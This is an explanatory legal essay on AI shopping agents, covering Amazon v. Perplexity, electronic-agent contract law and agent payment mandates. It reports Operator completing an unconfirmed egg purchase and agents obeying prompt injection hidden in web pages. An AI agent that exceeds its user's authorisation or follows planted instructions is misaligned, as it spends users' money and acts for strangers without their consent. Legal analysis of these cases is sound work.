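In August 2026 a US federal appeals court had to choose among these candidates in Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. According to the opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. A request like the `POST` message described earlier would therefore come from the user's computer, but the instructions that led to it would come from Perplexity's servers.

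Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon (2025) complained in a cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity was deliberately evading identification and that Comet was reportedly vulnerable to prompt injection. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

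Perplexity described its agent differently in public and in court. In public, it accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", as CX Dive reported. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) reports that in court Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details. Hired workers act and Safari presumably doesn't, so only the public description seems to imply that the agent itself acts.

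On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems while the case continued, and required it to destroy the data they had collected. Chesney relied on a 2016 case in which the start-up Power Ventures had permission from Facebook's users but kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. By the same reasoning, a customer's consent could not override Amazon's refusal. The appeals court paused Chesney's order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

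At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The judges first found that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. They then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

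The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the Ninth Circuit judges read "whoever" as meaning a person, so the Assistant could not be the one who accessed Amazon. However advanced the Assistant is, they wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The word "whoever" rules out the Assistant but not Perplexity, because the definition the judges cited includes companies. To choose between Perplexity and the user, the judges also needed their finding that her browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not.

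The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, and they worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of users who helped Perplexity get in. Amazon's Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges again asked which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and decided it was the user. They did so even though California defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, which Perplexity arguably does because its instructions lead to the clicks.

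The judges wrote in their opinion, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided only what was likely on the evidence so far, and only about access under these two statutes. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that they left room for claims based on contract or tort (civil wrongs such as trespass), and for a different result if a provider had more control over its agent. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

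On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported Amazon, saying the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the Assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

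Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. This accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on a description of what those servers do. The digital rights group EFF says the judges credited its brief with explaining the system most clearly. It calls their conclusion both technically and legally right, but the conclusion would be right only if the system works as described.

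### If the browser runs on the provider's computers

Wu's main criticism is that the result depends on where the software runs. Many agents use a browser on their provider's computers, as OpenAI's now can. Suppose a user asks for the same coffee filters through Comet one week and through such an agent the next. The model could write the same commands, and the shop could receive the same order. But in the second week the provider's computer would contact the shop, so the provider might be the one accessing it.

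The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by moving the browser to another machine, without changing how the agent makes choices.

Which computer connected to which is a reasonable test under a law against breaking into computers, but it is a poor general test of who acted, and courts have not always used it. Eric Goldman, commenting on the Amazon ruling below McCarthy's article, recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, a company that offered video recording as a remote service. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman thinks the Amazon ruling encourages courts to examine what a provider does to help its users, and that a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will become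 the one who acts.

Wu proposes to ask whose purposes the agent was serving. A provider whose agent follows its user's directions would share her permission to use the site, wherever the software ran. The provider would lose that protection if it used her session for its own purposes. For example, an agent might buy her filters and, while signed in as her, also copy the price of every coffee product for a service its provider sells. Wu takes this test from agency law, under which delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose.

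The test is hard to apply to prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions hidden in a page and so acts for a stranger rather than for its user or provider. Wu would withdraw the protection only if the access served the provider's own ends, so a hijacked visit would apparently still count as authorised by the user. A court could instead treat the stranger as the one who accessed the site, as it might if he had taken over the user's computer in some other way.

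A different problem arises when the user gives less direction. The judges observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. But suppose an agent runs every month, detects that the filters are running low and picks a shop its user has never heard of. The user set it running, but it would be odd to say that she *intentionally* accessed that shop's computers. The provider didn't choose the shop either. If a program can't be the "whoever" in the statute, perhaps nobody did what the statute prohibits. The law firm Shumaker says more generally that, under laws about what a person "knows" or "intends", courts may have to decide whose conduct and intent to attribute to the agent's actions.

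Being the one who legally acts can put a user's Amazon account at risk. Users have agreed to Amazon's terms, which, according to Wu, let Amazon close the accounts of people who send agents in violation of those terms. Wu adds that nothing in the record suggests Amazon has closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

### How a program can make a contract

The Ninth Circuit decided who enters a website. Who buys something there is a matter of contract law, which legislators adapted to automatic ordering long before language models could make purchases.

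The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute adopted by every US state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and an individual can also form one. So the purchase of the filters can be valid even if nobody looked at the $4.29 total. A federal statute of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

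The official comments to the 1999 act describe an electronic agent as a tool, and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The comments add that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

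Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent under the law of agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of that law, describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. A program can't, so the *Restatement* classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

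This can leave a user worse off than sending a human assistant would. An assistant who buys something without permission binds the employer only in certain cases, such as when the employer has led the shop to believe that the assistant had authority, or accepts the purchase afterwards. Otherwise the shop can usually claim against the assistant, but it cannot claim against a program.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, as a template that countries can enact. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't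 expect it. A shop should probably suspect a mistake if a household customer orders 4,000 packs of filters, but it has no reason to suspect one if the order is for one pack of size 2.

When both sides use programs, it may be unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the trading software until the trades. That approach suited a program that always gave the same output for the same input and whose author had chosen its prices. It would be much harder to apply to a language model, because its developers have no beliefs about a particular order for filters.

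### A dozen eggs for $31

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. He had given it access to his Instacart grocery delivery account. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him to confirm the order. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have asked.

A dispute over $31 is unlikely to reach an appeals court, but under the general rules on electronic agents, the order was probably Fowler's. The seller received an ordinary order from a signed-in customer and had no way of knowing that he had asked only for a search. The 1999 act lets an individual undo a mistake only if he made it himself while dealing with the other side's program and that program gave him no chance to correct it. Here, Fowler's own program made the mistake. The Model Law's provision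 on unexpected actions would not help him either. He could not reasonably have expected a purchase after OpenAI had said that Operator would ask first, but the seller had no reason to know that the purchase was unexpected.

Fowler might next ask his card company for a refund. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and card companies often waive even that. But the statute defines unauthorised use as use by "a person other than the cardholder" who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Operator isn't a person, and by giving it access to his account, Fowler may also have made it appear to have authority. If he ate the eggs, he also benefited. So the rule that a program is only a tool, which protected Comet's provider from Amazon, could prevent an agent's user from getting a refund.

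Fowler could still argue that OpenAI's product did not work as the company had said it would, and his chances would depend on consumer law and the terms he had accepted. Under the general rules, the seller would most likely keep the money and Fowler would bear the loss unless someone chose to refund him. Fowler can be the buyer in law even if, as the second view holds, Operator bought the eggs and should not have, because that view concerns what chose and placed the order, while the law concerns who has to pay for it.

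### What a signed mandate would prove

Much of the difficulty for Fowler is that the seller had no record of what he had asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, is meant to supply such a record. It uses mandates, which are statements that a user signs with a cryptographic key, so that others can check who signed and whether anyone has altered the text. A user who is present signs the finished cart, with its exact contents and price. A user who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand. Without the technical fields, one for the coffee filters might contain:

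```
item: coffee filters, size 4
quantity: 1 pack
maximum total: $6.00
deliver by: Friday
```

The $4.29 pack satisfies every line, and anyone holding this record could show that a pack of size 2 does not. If Instacart had required a signed cart, Operator could not have completed its order without Fowler's approval. If he had signed an intent mandate with a limit of $15, the total of $31.43 would have exceeded that limit. But if he had signed one for "the cheapest eggs" with no limit, the mandate would have been evidence against him.

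The card networks have added records of their own. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token that the network can tie to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its messages to the shop. Each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
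|---|---|---|
| The user's session and saved card | The order came through her account | Whether she asked for it |
| A message signed by the agent | Which agent sent it | Who told the agent to buy |
| A card token tied to the agent | She let this agent use her card, within any limits she set | Whether she wanted these goods |
| An intent mandate | The conditions she accepted beforehand | Whether the agent chose well within them |
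| A signed cart | The goods and total she approved | Whether she read them |

Even a genuine mandate can't prove that nobody steered the agent. A web page could persuade it to buy a $5.99 pack instead of the $4.29 one, and the order would still meet every condition.

These records also don't determine who bears a loss. The card networks' ordinary dispute rules mostly distinguish payments the cardholder did not authorise from purchases that went wrong, for instance because the goods never came or were not as described. In an online purchase, the shop usually bears the loss from fraud, unless the cardholder proved her identity to her bank, in which case the bank usually does. If an agent uses its owner's genuine token to buy accurately described filters in the wrong size, the purchase fits neither category well, because nobody stole the card and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

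### Tools that may still act

A being can act without legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. The Ninth Circuit's statement that the Assistant is a tool therefore doesn't show that a language model only writes. A dog that bites a postman has acted, even though its owner may have to pay because the dog is not a legal person. Roman law treated slaves as property, yet they acted when they bought and sold goods on their owners' behalf. A shell company with no staff, by contrast, is a legal person but does nothing by itself.

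Courts have practical reasons to hold the person or company behind an agent responsible, rather than the agent itself. A judgment against Operator would have been worthless to Fowler, since Operator owns nothing. Letting a company blame its software would also leave the injured party with nobody to sue, which is close to what Timaite and Castelle fear from talk of "agentic" models. In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, whom the chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the argument remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay.

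The judges in the Amazon case did not find that the Assistant makes no choices. Amazon had argued that bad purchases by the Assistant would hurt Amazon's reputation. According to SCC Online, the judges answered that users would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it. This is weak evidence of agency, because people also blame their satnav, but it shows that the judges could call the Assistant a tool and still expect users to blame it.

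The drafters of the 1999 act reasoned that a tool's user is responsible for the results because the tool has no volition. The rule could hold without that reason. An employer has to pay for the damage a delivery driver does at work, even though the driver has volition. A user could likewise be bound by her web agent's orders whether the agent acts or merely writes.
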